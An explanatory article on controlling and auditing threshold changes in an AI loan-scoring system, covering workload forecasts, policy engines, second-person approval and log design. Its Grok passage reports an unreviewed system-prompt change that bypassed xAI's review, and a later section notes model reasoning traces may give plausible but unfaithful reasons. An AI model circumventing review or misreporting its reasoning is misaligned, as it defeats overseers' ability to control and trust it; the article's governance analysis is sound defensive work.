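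StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. Changes outside an authorised plan still need FDA review. For the lender's cut-off, the description would give the range from 660 to 690. The protocol might require a test on the previous month's applications, and the impact assessment would cover defaults, differences between groups of applicants, and the loan officers' workload.

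The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but the European arrangement has no such independent check for credit scoring. Under Article 43, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment. A permitted range is then only as trustworthy as the provider's tests, and a lender should ask to see those tests before relying on the range.

Even a change within a well-tested range can have unforeseen effects outside the system. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward. The monitor sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first system's risk rating. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a change control plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The monitor may then perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because a "high-risk" rating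 now means something slightly different. Loan officers are in a similar position, since their workload depends on a cut-off that someone else sets.

### Forecast the effect on reviewers

Raising the cut-off from 680 to 700 looks like a cautious change because more applicants get a human decision. It is also small, at about 3%. Its effect on the loan officers depends on how many people score between the two values. Let $N$ be the number of applications a day, $p$ the share that falls in this band, $t$ the minutes an officer spends on each case and $h$ the hours in an officer's working day. The number of extra officers needed is

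$$\frac{N \times p \times t}{60 \times h}.$$

If 5% of the lender's 9,600 daily applications score from 680 up to 700, the change sends 480 more cases a day to officers. At six minutes each, that is 48 hours of work a day, which requires six officers working eight hours each.

Suppose 20% of applicants already scored below 680. The lender would have needed 24 officers to handle those 1,920 daily cases. After the change, the same officers have 2,400. They can keep spending six minutes on each case and let 480 a day pile up, or they can clear the queue by cutting the average to 4.8 minutes. If they clear the queue, a 3% change to the cutoff shortens the average review by a fifth, and this affects even applicants the change was never meant to reach. Hurried review can become a formality, and an approval in the log would look the same whether or not the review was careful.

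This also makes the change legally significant. If the original assessment of human oversight assumed that officers had six minutes per case, an unplanned change that leaves them with less could affect compliance. The lender could answer that 4.8 minutes is still adequate or that it will hire more staff. Either answer might be correct, but the lender would have no evidence for it if an operator changed the cut-off at 14:02:00 without a forecast.

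The lender can easily forecast the effect of a change by counting last month's applications with scores between the old and new values. The range from 660 to 690 would have prevented the operator from choosing 700 without a new assessment, but it still permits a move to 690. If scores are spread evenly across the band, that move adds 240 cases a day, enough work for three officers. The lender could therefore also require another person's approval for any change likely to add or remove more than 100 reviews a day. An operator acting alone could then move the cut-off by about four points.

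The limit on reviews matters because the distribution of scores can change. If a tenth of applicants, rather than a twentieth, fell between 680 and 700, the same move would require twelve extra officers. A forecast based on last month would miss a sudden shift, so the lender also has to watch the queue after the change. One of Paul and Nandy's automated checks compares reviewers' capacity with the number of cases waiting.

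### How much freedom operators should have

Organisations have good reasons to let operators act quickly. A faulty data feed, for example, could inflate applicants' scores and lead the system to approve people who can't afford to repay. If the operator had to wait two working days for a committee, the lender would process another 19,200 applications in the meantime. CERRE's paper argues more broadly that, because developers routinely update AI systems, companies might avoid improving them if too many updates counted as substantial modifications. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule. The paper states that its views are its author's alone, and it takes the opposing concern seriously.

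Many small changes can add up to a system that nobody has assessed. For example, the lender might raise its cut-off to 700 in four weekly steps of five points. Each step would add about 120 cases a day, or one and a half officers' work, which a manager might reasonably expect the team to absorb. After all four, the team would be six officers short. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, although it acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden.

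A lender can get much of the benefit with little effort by measuring every change from the assessed value of 680 rather than from last week's value. To do this, it has to keep the policy version that the provider assessed and compare the current version with it. The comparison should cover all the settings at once, because a higher cut-off and a new referral rule may each be harmless alone but together overload the same officers.

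Another option is to let urgent changes take effect first and have someone check them soon afterwards. Paul and Nandy's framework does this for changes it detects in a running system. Less serious changes trigger automated tests within four hours, more serious ones also require a manual review within 48 hours, and an unexpected new capability leads to a full reassessment. In trials on two company systems, the framework reproduced all the findings of a manual expert audit with roughly 75% less labour. The trials are good evidence that automation can speed up checking, but they do not establish that four or 48 hours is soon enough. The lender processes 4,800 applications in four working hours. A later check is therefore a reasonable safeguard when a change makes some applicants wait, but a poor one when it causes the lender to pay out loans wrongly.

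Stopping the system should be the easiest intervention, since delay does the most harm when something has gone badly wrong. But if an operator pauses automatic approvals, all 9,600 daily applications go to loan officers. At six minutes each, that is 960 hours of work, a full day for 120 officers, and the lender has 24. The lender needs to decide beforehand which applicants will wait and for how long. Otherwise, the operator may hesitate to pause approvals, or the officers may approve applications with little review to clear the queue.

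## Make a policy change that can be traced

Suppose the lender still wants a cut-off of 700. It has assessed the system at that value, extended the permitted range to include it and found six more loan officers. If an operator simply typed 700 into a settings page, the log would record only the new number and the time. An investigator could tell that the rule had changed, but not why, whether anyone else had agreed, or whether the whole system had applied it. The table follows the change from 680 to 700, which takes effect at 14:02:00, through a fuller procedure that leaves evidence at every step.

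| Step | What the operator's screen shows | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Current cut-off, who set it and when, with the new value beside it | Old and new values, reason, proposer, and the policy version the proposal starts from |
| Automatic checks | Each check and the limit it applies | Every result, including failures |
| Trial on past cases | How many applications would take a different route, and the extra reviews a day | The cases, both policy versions and the results |
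| Approval by a second person | The exact change, the reason and the trial results | Approver, time, and approval or rejection with a reason |
| Activation | The planned time and time zone, with "scheduled" and "active" as separate states | The new policy version and its start time |
| Confirmation | Every server and the version it is running | Each server's version, the time it switched and any errors |
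| Expiry or reversal | The end time and the version that will return | A new entry for the return, with all earlier entries kept |

### Propose, test and approve

The reason for the change should be specific enough for another person to check later. "Risk appetite" is too vague. "Defaults among applicants who scored 680 to 699 rose from 4% to 6% last year" gives an investigator a claim to compare with the data.

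The log should also record rejected proposals. Otherwise, an operator can take a proposal that one manager rejected to another who approves it, and the log will show only the approval. An approver who can see the rejection will also recognise the same change if it is proposed again in small steps.

For the trial, the lender runs past applications through both policy versions and uses the results to update its forecast of extra reviews. The system approved everyone who scored from 680 to 699 at the time, so for older cases the lender knows who repaid and can test the operator's reason for the change. A trial of a lower cut-off would be weaker, because nobody knows whether the applicants whom officers turned down would have repaid.

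The second approver needs to be a different person, but software can fail to enforce this. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes open-source software that records the work of AI agents and controls which versions of their components go into use. In one part of the software, earlier releases created a signing key for any new name, so one person could propose a change and approve it under a second name. The current release accepts only keys that a trusted list ties to a proposer or an approver. Whoever controls the list still decides which person each key represents, so the lender should not give that control to anyone who proposes or approves changes.

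NovaFabric also lets one person strengthen a protection but requires a second person's agreement to relax it, for example by reducing the number of required approvals. This is a good default because someone who fears harm can act at once. The rule is harder to apply to a cut-off, because raising the cut-off guards against bad loans but also adds to the loan officers' workload. An operator could call the increase a strengthening and act alone, so the lender still needs its limit on extra reviews, whichever way the cut-off moves.

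An approval can also go out of date before anyone acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is allowed to approve insurance claims below $5,000 by itself. It approves a claim for $4,800, but before payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The paper's proposed controller records the facts and rules behind each approval and withdraws permission to act if any of them changes.

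The lender can apply the same idea to the policy change itself. Suppose another operator adds a referral rule at noon. The forecast the approver saw that morning is now wrong, so the system should check at activation that the proposal is based on the current policy version. If it isn't, the proposal goes back for a new trial.

### How a policy engine applies the change

If the cut-off is part of the lending program's code, engineers have to release a new version to change it. A *policy engine* is a separate program that holds the rules, so they can be changed without a new release of the lending program. The lending program sends the engine the facts of a case, the engine applies the rules and returns an answer, and the lending program carries it out. For a score of 690, the engine would return "approve" before the change and "refer to an officer" after it.

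Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a widely used open-source policy engine. OPA's *Bundles* explains that the engine regularly downloads an archive of rules and data, called a bundle, from a central server. OPA loads the new bundle while it continues to answer requests, then enforces the new rules immediately, without a restart. The lender could keep the comparison in a rule file and the number 700 in a data file, so that most changes require editing only the data.

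A bundle can include a *revision*, a label that identifies its exact contents. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* lists the fields of each log entry, which include the revision at the time of evaluation, the input, the result and a timestamp. The lender's log therefore records the policy version for every automated decision, and no programmer has to remember to add it.

This works only if the lender gives each bundle a revision label and keeps every governance parameter in a bundle. The label is optional, and OPA can also take data from outside the bundle. If an operator changed the cut-off that way, entries from before and after 14:02:00 would have the same revision.

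OPA's rules about which decisions to leave out of the log are also policy, so a new bundle could both raise the cut-off and stop logging approvals. An approver who sees only "680 to 700" would miss the second change, so the screen has to show every difference between the two versions.

Another reason to keep rules outside the AI model is that instructions to a language model make a violation less likely but cannot prevent one, because the model may ignore or misread them (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*). A separate engine can block an action if the action has to pass through it.

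Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that existing policy engines judge each request in isolation and can only allow or deny it. The objection about allowing or denying is too strong for OPA, which can return a result of any type according to its documentation, including "refer to an officer". The isolation problem does affect the lender, because OPA won't know how many cases are waiting for review unless the lending software counts them and sends the number with each request.

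The lender also has to decide what happens when the engine is missing. NovaFabric uses OPA for its own approval rules, and if OPA isn't installed, it displays a warning and allows most requests. That may suit a developer trying the software on a laptop, but a lender should hold the applications instead.

### Confirm that every server has the change

A large system runs on several servers, and each needs the new version of the policy. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after one of its servers missed an update. That update was new program code rather than a setting, but a policy change can also miss a server.

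The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated Knight Capital. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician preparing Knight's order-routing system for a new trading programme copied the code to only seven of eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake.

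The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. On the seven updated servers, the flag started the new function. On the eighth, it started Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares and had not retested Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

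Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Staff then made things worse by trying to reverse the update. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still had the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

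A policy engine can automate much of that double-check. According to Open Policy Agent's *Status*, OPA can report which revision each server is using, when it last activated a bundle and any errors. But a server that nobody has set up to report won't appear in the results, so the lender has to compare the reports with a separate list of its servers. Otherwise, it could conclude that all eight servers are updated when only seven have reported. It can also send a test application with a score of 690 through each server to confirm that the new cut-off works.

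Someone also has to receive the errors and act on them. If a new bundle fails its checks, OPA keeps using the old one, which is safer than running without rules but leaves that server on a cut-off of 680.

Reversals need the same care. NovaFabric lets an operator return to an earlier version without the usual approval only if the history shows that version was in production. This stops someone from passing off a new policy as an old one. It would not have stopped Knight from returning to its old code, which had been in production for years. Returning from 700 to 680 is fairly safe because a score means the same thing under both versions. If the lender has also changed what a field in the application means, it should test the old rules on current applications before restoring them.

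### Count the decisions made under the old rule

Even when every update succeeds, servers disagree for a while. OPA's documentation calls its bundles "eventually consistent", meaning that servers end up with the same policy but not at the same moment. Suppose each of the lender's servers checks for a new policy every 60 seconds, starting at a random point in the minute. After the lender publishes the change at 14:02:00, a server may pick it up at once or take up to a minute, so the average delay is 30 seconds. If the lender makes $\lambda$ decisions a minute and its servers check every $T$ minutes, the expected number of decisions under the old rule after the change is

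$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} = \frac{20 \times 1}{2} = 10.$$

If the servers share the work equally, having more of them narrows the spread around this average without changing it. With one server, the figure could be anything from 0 to about 20, while with many it will usually be close to 10.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is slower by default, with a wait of 60 to 120 seconds between policy downloads, according to its *Configuration* page. If the waits are spread evenly over that range, the average delay before a change is downloaded is about 47 seconds, and about 16 decisions use the old rule in that time. The delay is slightly more than half the 90-second average wait because a change is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one.

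The delay hardly matters for the change to the cut-off. Only one in twenty applicants scores from 680 to 699, so ten decisions under the old rule would wrongly approve an average of 0.5 applicants. The delay matters more for a pause, because about four in five applicants score above the cut-off. If the instruction to pause approvals reaches the servers in the same way, the system will approve about eight more loans after the operator presses the button. OPA can reduce the delay with *long polling*, in which the central server holds each request open and replies when it has an update. The lender could also build the pause into the lending software, so that it does not depend on policy downloads.

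The lender can make the servers switch together by setting a future activation time. For example, it could publish the new policy at 13:55, to take effect at 14:02:00. Every server should have the policy by then, so their switch times would differ only by the differences between their clocks. OPA enforces a bundle as soon as it loads, so the lender would have to write the time into the rule, with a cut-off of 680 before 14:02:00 and 700 from then on. The bundle's revision would then be the same before and after the change, so the log would also need to record which cut-off the system used.

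A stricter remedy is to let a server decide only when it can confirm that its policy is current. This prevents decisions under an outdated rule, but lending stops whenever the central policy server is down, and a one-hour failure would hold up 1,200 applications. OPA can instead be set up to keep working during a failure. It saves the latest bundle to disk and, after a restart, uses that copy if the central server is unavailable. A compromise is to let servers use a policy for a limited time after confirming it, such as five minutes, and then hold cases until they can confirm it again.

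A future activation time is probably enough for a planned change to the cut-off. The stricter check makes more sense for a permission to pay out money, because a few decisions under the old rule could be expensive and hard to undo.

### Settle cases already in progress

Neither remedy determines which rule should apply to someone who applied at 14:01:50 and received a score at 14:02:05. The lender could use the policy in force when the application arrived or the one in force when the system decides. The first is easier to defend because the result does not depend on how busy the servers were. However, some applications stay open for weeks, and the lender wouldn't want to keep applying a rule it had withdrawn as faulty.

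The lender should therefore write a transition rule into the change, such as "applications received before 14:02:00 keep the old cut-off, unless this change corrects a fault". Bhadane and colleagues treat an unclear policy version as a failure in its own right, for example when a transition leaves a case under neither the old version nor the new one. Their controller pauses such a case until someone decides which rule applies.

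Approved loans that the lender has not yet paid out raise the same problem. The controller that Bhadane and colleagues propose would recheck the approval just before payment. They tested it on 42 scripted cases, in which later events made 15 approvals invalid. The controller identified every invalid approval, 14 of them before the action took place. A comparison system that never rechecked approvals identified none.

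That result shows that the design works as intended, but not that it is better than realistic alternatives. The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and they acknowledge that a simpler system that checked current policy at the moment of payment could have caught many of the same problems. Rechecking also made more work for people, who received 14 of the 43 proposed actions instead of 5. For an ordinary change in the cut-off, the lender would do better to honour approvals it has already announced. It could keep the second check for changes that deal with fraud or faults.

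### When someone bypasses the procedure

In May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem ended after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

xAI's statement is unusually useful because it admits that a review process existed. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reproduces part of it, which puts the change at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on 14 May. California was on daylight time that day, so even this timestamp leaves an hour's doubt. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of changes to the instructions. xAI did not disclose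 who that was or, as heise online noted, how it was possible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February.

xAI announced three remedies, quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It would publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The added checks matter most, but xAI did not explain in its statement how they would work. Publication helps outsiders examine the changes that xAI declares, but someone who can alter the live instructions without review can leave the published copy unchanged. Monitoring can shorten an incident, but only after Grok has started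 giving bad answers.

An organisation can make review much harder to avoid by having its servers reject unreviewed policy changes. OPA supports this with digital signatures. The lender gives each server a public key, and the server then activates only bundles signed with the matching private key. If the approval system holds the private key and signs a bundle only after a second person agrees, an operator can't put an unreviewed cut-off into use by uploading a file. Signature checking is optional, and OPA accepts unsigned bundles without it. The protection also fails if a single operator can access the private key or change the servers' configuration.

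### Approve emergency changes afterwards

Knight had no emergency procedure. Its technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders, and the SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system from the market.

The lender should decide in advance what one operator may do alone in an emergency. This could be limited to pausing approvals, withdrawing a permission or returning to a recently approved policy version. The operator gives a reason at the time, and a second person reviews the change by a fixed deadline, such as the end of the next working day. The log entry should be labeled as an emergency change from the start, so that nobody later mistakes the delayed approval for an ordinary one.

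NovaFabric offers a model for handling exceptions to its approval rules. An authorised approver must sign each exception, which applies to one item and expires at a stated time. The exception takes effect only once the software has logged it. That condition is sensible for most exceptions, but a pause should work even when the log is down, with staff recording it as soon as they can.

Whether a change should expire automatically also depends on what it does. If an operator temporarily lowers the cut-off and nobody confirms the decision, the old value should return. But if the operator pauses approvals because of a faulty data feed, the pause should last until someone deliberately ends it, because the system could start approving bad loans again if the pause expired automatically.

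Emergency changes become routine because they are quicker. An operator with a deadline calls a change urgent, and nothing obvious goes wrong. When the second person reviews it the next day, the new cut-off is already in effect and reversing it would take another change, so approving it is easier. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers with too many requests or too little time may become a rubber stamp, and approval after the fact adds to that risk.

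The lender can watch for this by counting how many changes take the emergency route, how many the second person rejects and how often operators renew a temporary change. If emergency changes rise from 2 in 40 to 15 in 40, the system may have become less stable, or the normal route may be too slow. If normal approval takes two days, putting a second approver on call will probably help more than another reminder to reserve the emergency route for emergencies.

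## Choose what each log entry records

Suppose someone applies for a loan a few minutes after the cut-off rises to 700 and scores 690. A loan officer turns them down that afternoon. The applicant may not complain until months later, when the officer has forgotten the case and any details missing from the log are probably lost. The lender should therefore list the questions an auditor would ask about this refusal and include a field in the log entry for each answer.

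*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) proposes ten such questions for decisions that involve judgement. Most are predictable, such as who decided, on what material and under which rule. Others are easy to forget, such as where someone can challenge the decision and what it does not establish. If the officer refuses because the repayments are too high for the applicant's income, the refusal is not evidence that the applicant fails to pay debts, but a colleague who later finds only "refused" in the file may assume that it is.

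Brandes tests each of the ten questions by imagining a record that answers only the other nine. The question stays on the list if, without its answer, a reader could no longer explain the decision, judge how far to rely on it, repeat it or challenge it. The lender can test its own log fields the same way and drop any that readers don't need for these tasks.

A log should let a reviewer judge whether the decision process was appropriate, as well as replay the decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, a 2026 paper, observes that many logs hold enough data only for the replay. Repeating the lender's comparison of 690 with 700 would produce the same referral, but it wouldn't show whether anyone had the authority to set the threshold at 700.

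### Five things an auditor has to establish

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and give two measures for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details kept for each | The log shows a referral but not the score |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the phases of the process that the log shows; total length of the missing phases | The log omits a failed first attempt to score the application |
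| Policy checkability | Did it comply with the rules? | Share of rules that the log can settle; time from a violation to the point when the log reveals it | The log omits the policy version |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered | The log names the server that applied the cut-off but not the operator who set it |
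| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it | An administrator can change 690 to 650 unnoticed |

Using only one measure per dimension would hide some failures. If the lender logs all 2,400 daily referrals but keeps only three of the ten details an auditor needs, it scores 100% for recording actions but 30% for recording them usefully. Two logs may each omit one phase in ten, but the missing phase could be a single step in one and a thousand steps in the other.

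Nian and colleagues acknowledge a problem with measuring phases. If a log contains no appeal, either the applicant did not appeal or the software failed to record it. The lender can reduce this doubt by recording when something did not happen. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) does this for overrides by requiring every entry to state whether one occurred, so an auditor never has to guess what a blank means.

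A system counts as auditable under this framework if it reaches a chosen threshold in all five dimensions, but the paper gives no guidance on choosing the thresholds. The lender should aim to record every loan decision and policy update, because a missing entry could be the one in dispute. The framework covers only rules that a program can check from recorded facts, such as "a second person must approve each change", which excludes rules like "treat applicants with respect".

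### What one missing field costs

Suppose the lender logs twelve facts about each referral but not which officer decided it. Three of the lender's rules depend on the officer's identity: nobody may decide a relative's application, only senior officers may refuse large loans, and a different officer must handle any appeal. After 250 working days, the log would contain 7.2 million facts about referrals, but nobody could use it to check whether officers had followed these three rules in any given case.

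This is the same problem as a log without the cut-off history, and Nian and colleagues put it exactly in a proposition. Let $F$ be the set of fields that a rule needs, and $R$ the set of fields that an auditor can recover from all the entries relevant to that rule. The auditor can reach a verdict only if

$$F \subseteq R.$$

Logging more events of the same kind does not help, because the condition does not depend on the number of entries. Later analysis cannot restore the missing field either, unless the surviving records contain some trace of it.

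The proposition is slightly too strict for rules with several conditions. If a senior officer must decide within two working days, a decision that took five days breaks the rule regardless of who made it. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove a violation when a field is missing from the log, but cannot prove compliance.

A record can also contain every required field but leave an answer blank. Brandes ran a standard automatic format check on 164 deliberately damaged versions of three invented records. The check rejected all 51 versions with a required section missing and accepted the other 113, including 60 with a blank answer. Brandes designed the damage to show this weakness, so the figures do not indicate how often real records have blanks. But because a format check can accept blanks, the lender's software should reject empty answers as well as missing fields.

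A false answer is harder to catch because a check of the record alone cannot distinguish it from a true one. Brandes notes that some practitioners surveyed by Chappidi et al. described colleagues falsifying records.

### Compare existing lists of fields

The lender can start from the common set of fields, or *schema*, that Ojewale and colleagues propose for events in the life of a language model. Each entry has its own identifier, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. It also has a free-form field for details and fields that make changes to the log detectable.

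The schema puts human decisions on the same timeline as technical events. A technical entry might show that engineers finished training a model or changed the configuration of a live one. Human decisions have three types of entry:

- An *approval* authorises a step, such as putting a model into use.
- A *risk waiver* permits an exception to the usual controls, within a stated time or scope.
- An *attestation* is a statement that something is true, such as that testing was complete.

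Each of these entries records the person responsible, the reason or statement, what it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. An organisation can add stricter rules for its own sector, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

This works less well for runtime policy updates, because the schema has no common field for a policy version. The old and new values would go into the free-form details, where one programmer might write "threshold 700" and another "minimum score up by 20", so an auditor could not search for these changes reliably. The schema also has only one time per entry, but a change the lender publishes at 13:55 may not take effect until 14:02.

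The guide from AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, covers individual decisions better. It lists 19 kinds of information that records often contain, including the model's version and configuration parameters, the input data and its source, the output, and links to other records. A lender that followed the guide would probably store the cut-off of 700 with each referral.

But the list omits a setting's previous value, who approved the change, why, and when it took effect. The last item, which covers anything else the record needs to serve as evidence, would include these facts, but only if the lender thinks of them.

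Solozobov's schema comes closest to what the lender needs. It has fields for the policy version and, when a reviewer overrides the system, for the original output, the new decision, the reviewer and the reason. However, the policy version is not among the schema's ten mandatory fields, and the most basic type of entry can omit it. The lender should make this field mandatory, since it takes up only a few bytes and is needed to answer every question about the cut-off.

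### Write three linked entries

For the applicant who scored 690, the lender needs at least three entries. The first records the policy update and refers to earlier entries for the proposal and the trial.

| Field | Policy update | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | P-311 | Other entries can refer to it |
| Event | Policy update, normal route | Distinguishes it from an emergency change |
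| Policy version | 42, replacing 41 | Links later decisions to the settings in force |
| Change | Approval cut-off from 680 to 700; no other difference | Shows the old value and rules out hidden changes |
| Published | 12 November 2026, 13:55:00 UTC | Shows when servers could first download it |
| In effect from | 12 November 2026, 14:02:00 UTC | Shows when the new rule starts |
| Applies to | Applications received from that time on | Settles cases already in progress |
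| Proposed by | Operator 17 | Identifies who wanted the change |
| Approved by | Manager 4, at 11:20:00 UTC | Shows that a second person agreed beforehand |
| Reason | Defaults among applicants who scored 680 to 699 rose from 4% to 6% last year | Gives an auditor a claim to check |
| Earlier entries | Proposal P-309, trial P-310 | Lead to the evidence the manager saw |

The system writes the second entry when it refers the application to an officer.

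| Field | Automated referral | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | D-7204 | Other entries can refer to it |
| Case | A-5582 | Brings together everything about one application |
| Received | 12 November 2026, 14:07:09 UTC | Shows that the new cut-off applies |
| Decided | 12 November 2026, 14:07:12 UTC | Puts the referral in order with other events |
| Server | 5 | Helps to find a server that missed the update |
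| Model | Credit score model, version 3.2 | Identifies what produced the score |
| Input | Location of the stored application, with a fingerprint of its contents | Lets an auditor find the data and check that it is unchanged |
| Score | 690 | Lets an auditor test the case against any cut-off |
| Policy version | 42 | Leads to entry P-311 |
| Rule applied | Approve at 700 or more; condition not met | Exposes a server that reports version 42 but still uses 680 |
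| Result | Refer to an officer | Shows what the system did |
| Human involvement | None | Makes clear that nobody reviewed the referral itself |

The third entry records the refusal. This lender also uses a language model to summarise applicants' documents, so the entry identifies the summary the officer saw.

| Field | Officer's decision | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | D-7391, following D-7204 | Puts the steps in order |
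| Case | A-5582 | Links the decision to the application |
| Opened | 12 November 2026, 15:31:40 UTC | Shows when the officer could start reading |
| Decided | 12 November 2026, 15:37:52 UTC | Shows how long the case was open, though not how carefully the officer read it |
| Reviewer | Officer 9 | Identifies the person through a separate staff list |
| Material shown | Application, score and summary S-5582, with the versions of the summarising model and its instructions | Shows what the officer had available |
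| Rule applied | Affordability guideline, version 12 | Identifies the officer's rules, which can change too |
| System's proposal | None | Shows that the system left the outcome open |
| Decision | Refuse | Gives the outcome |
| Override | No | Keeps the count of overrides accurate |
| Reason | Repayments would take 46% of monthly income; the limit is 40% | Gives the applicant something specific to dispute |
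| Challenge | Appeal to a different officer within 30 days | Shows where a complaint should go |

An auditor who starts with the refusal can use the case number to find the referral and the policy version to find the operator and manager responsible for the cut-off. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, a 2026 paper on human corrections to AI-generated data descriptions, proposes a similar shared identifier so that one search retrieves a decision's whole history. It also proposes that the software require a named reviewer, a reason, and the model and prompt versions for each intervention.

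The score should have its own field, even though the result already shows that the applicant fell short. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, also from 2026, recommends storing a model's probabilities alongside the policy version and final result. With the scores on file, the lender could repeat its trial on November's referrals and count how many would have been approved at 680.

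If the applicant appeals, the lender should add a fourth entry and leave the first three unchanged. It should also add a new entry for facts that arrive much later, such as whether a borrower repaid.

### Keep the content or a fingerprint of it

A cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, but changing one digit of an applicant's income gives a different one. Anyone who has the original application can therefore use the hash to confirm that it matches the one the model used, but the application can't be reconstructed from the hash.

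Solozobov recommends recording personal inputs as hashes by default. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that entries could contain hashes or redacted summaries and point to fuller logs with more restricted access. Both approaches keep personal data out of a log that many people may read. But a hash can only be used to check whether a document matches the original. If the lender deletes the original application and keeps only its hash, nobody can check whether repayments would have taken 46% of the applicant's income.

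Hashing also gives little protection to values that are easy to guess. If scores run from 300 to 850, anyone can hash all 551 possible scores and see which one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then the lender has to protect the key.

A sensible compromise is to record the score, cut-off, result and reason in the log entry, and keep the application and payslips in a separate store with stricter access. The entry itself records only the location and hashes of those documents. The lender should also store the language model's summary in full, because running the model again may produce different wording.

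### Record every decision or a sample

Recording everything can be expensive for a system that makes millions of decisions an hour. Solozobov proposes three levels of detail: a minimal entry for every decision, more context for those that cross a risk threshold, and a complete entry for high-stakes ones. However, the software has to set the level before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute.

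The lender has little reason to limit what each entry records. If the entries for each application take up 5 kilobytes, 9,600 applications a day produce 48 megabytes, or 12 gigabytes over 250 working days, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Writing the entries need not slow the system much either. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them helped build, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds when it checked an AI agent's action and made a signed record of it.

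A random 1% sample would be enough to estimate average response times, but about 99 of every 100 disputed decisions would have no entry. Keeping full entries only for referrals would also be a mistake, because if one server missed the update and kept approving applicants who scored 690, the evidence would be in the approvals.

### Treat a model's reasons with caution

The lender's scoring model produces only a number, but a language model can also write an account of its reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log these *reasoning traces*, including plans the agent rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it.

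It is less clear how much such a trace proves. Solozobov points out that neural networks do not keep a separate list of the rules they applied or the alternatives they considered, so logging software can copy only what the model writes about them. That text is another output, and it may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result.

The lender should still keep the trace if the system produces one. Suppose the summary omits a recent pay rise and the trace includes the words "payslip unreadable". An investigator can then check the payslip and rerun the model with a clearer copy, though the trace alone doesn't prove why the pay rise is missing. The log should label the trace as the model's account, separate from facts such as the input and the model version.

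An explanation requested later is weaker evidence. Brandes compares this to US administrative law, where courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons added later. If the lender asks the model in March why it wrote a summary in November, the answer is new text produced after the complaint. The same caution applies when an officer fills in the reason for a refusal weeks later.

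### How complete logs are in practice

There is little direct evidence of how complete organisations' logs are. Nian and colleagues report a scan of six open-source AI agent projects that produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accepted input from a language model without checking it. The researchers argue that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but a project with insecure tools can still log every action, so the findings are only indirect evidence about auditability.

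The count may also far exceed the number of real faults. When the researchers used a later version of the same scanner on another open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 initial findings as likely false alarms. Many of these reflected that assistant's deliberately permissive design, so the same proportion may not apply to the six projects.

Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, examined logging more directly, using questionnaires about nine AI systems. They looked for five kinds of gap under the EU AI Act:

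- missing types of event;
- missing fields, or no link between inputs and outputs;
- logs kept for too short a time;
- manual logging, or logging only a sample;
- no link to the version of the system.

Experts identified logging gaps in two of the nine systems. One kept its logs for too short a time, and the other's logs had missing fields or links. The remaining seven may have had gaps that the questionnaires missed, because most questionnaires had only three or four questions, spread across several subjects, and organisations were describing their own practices.

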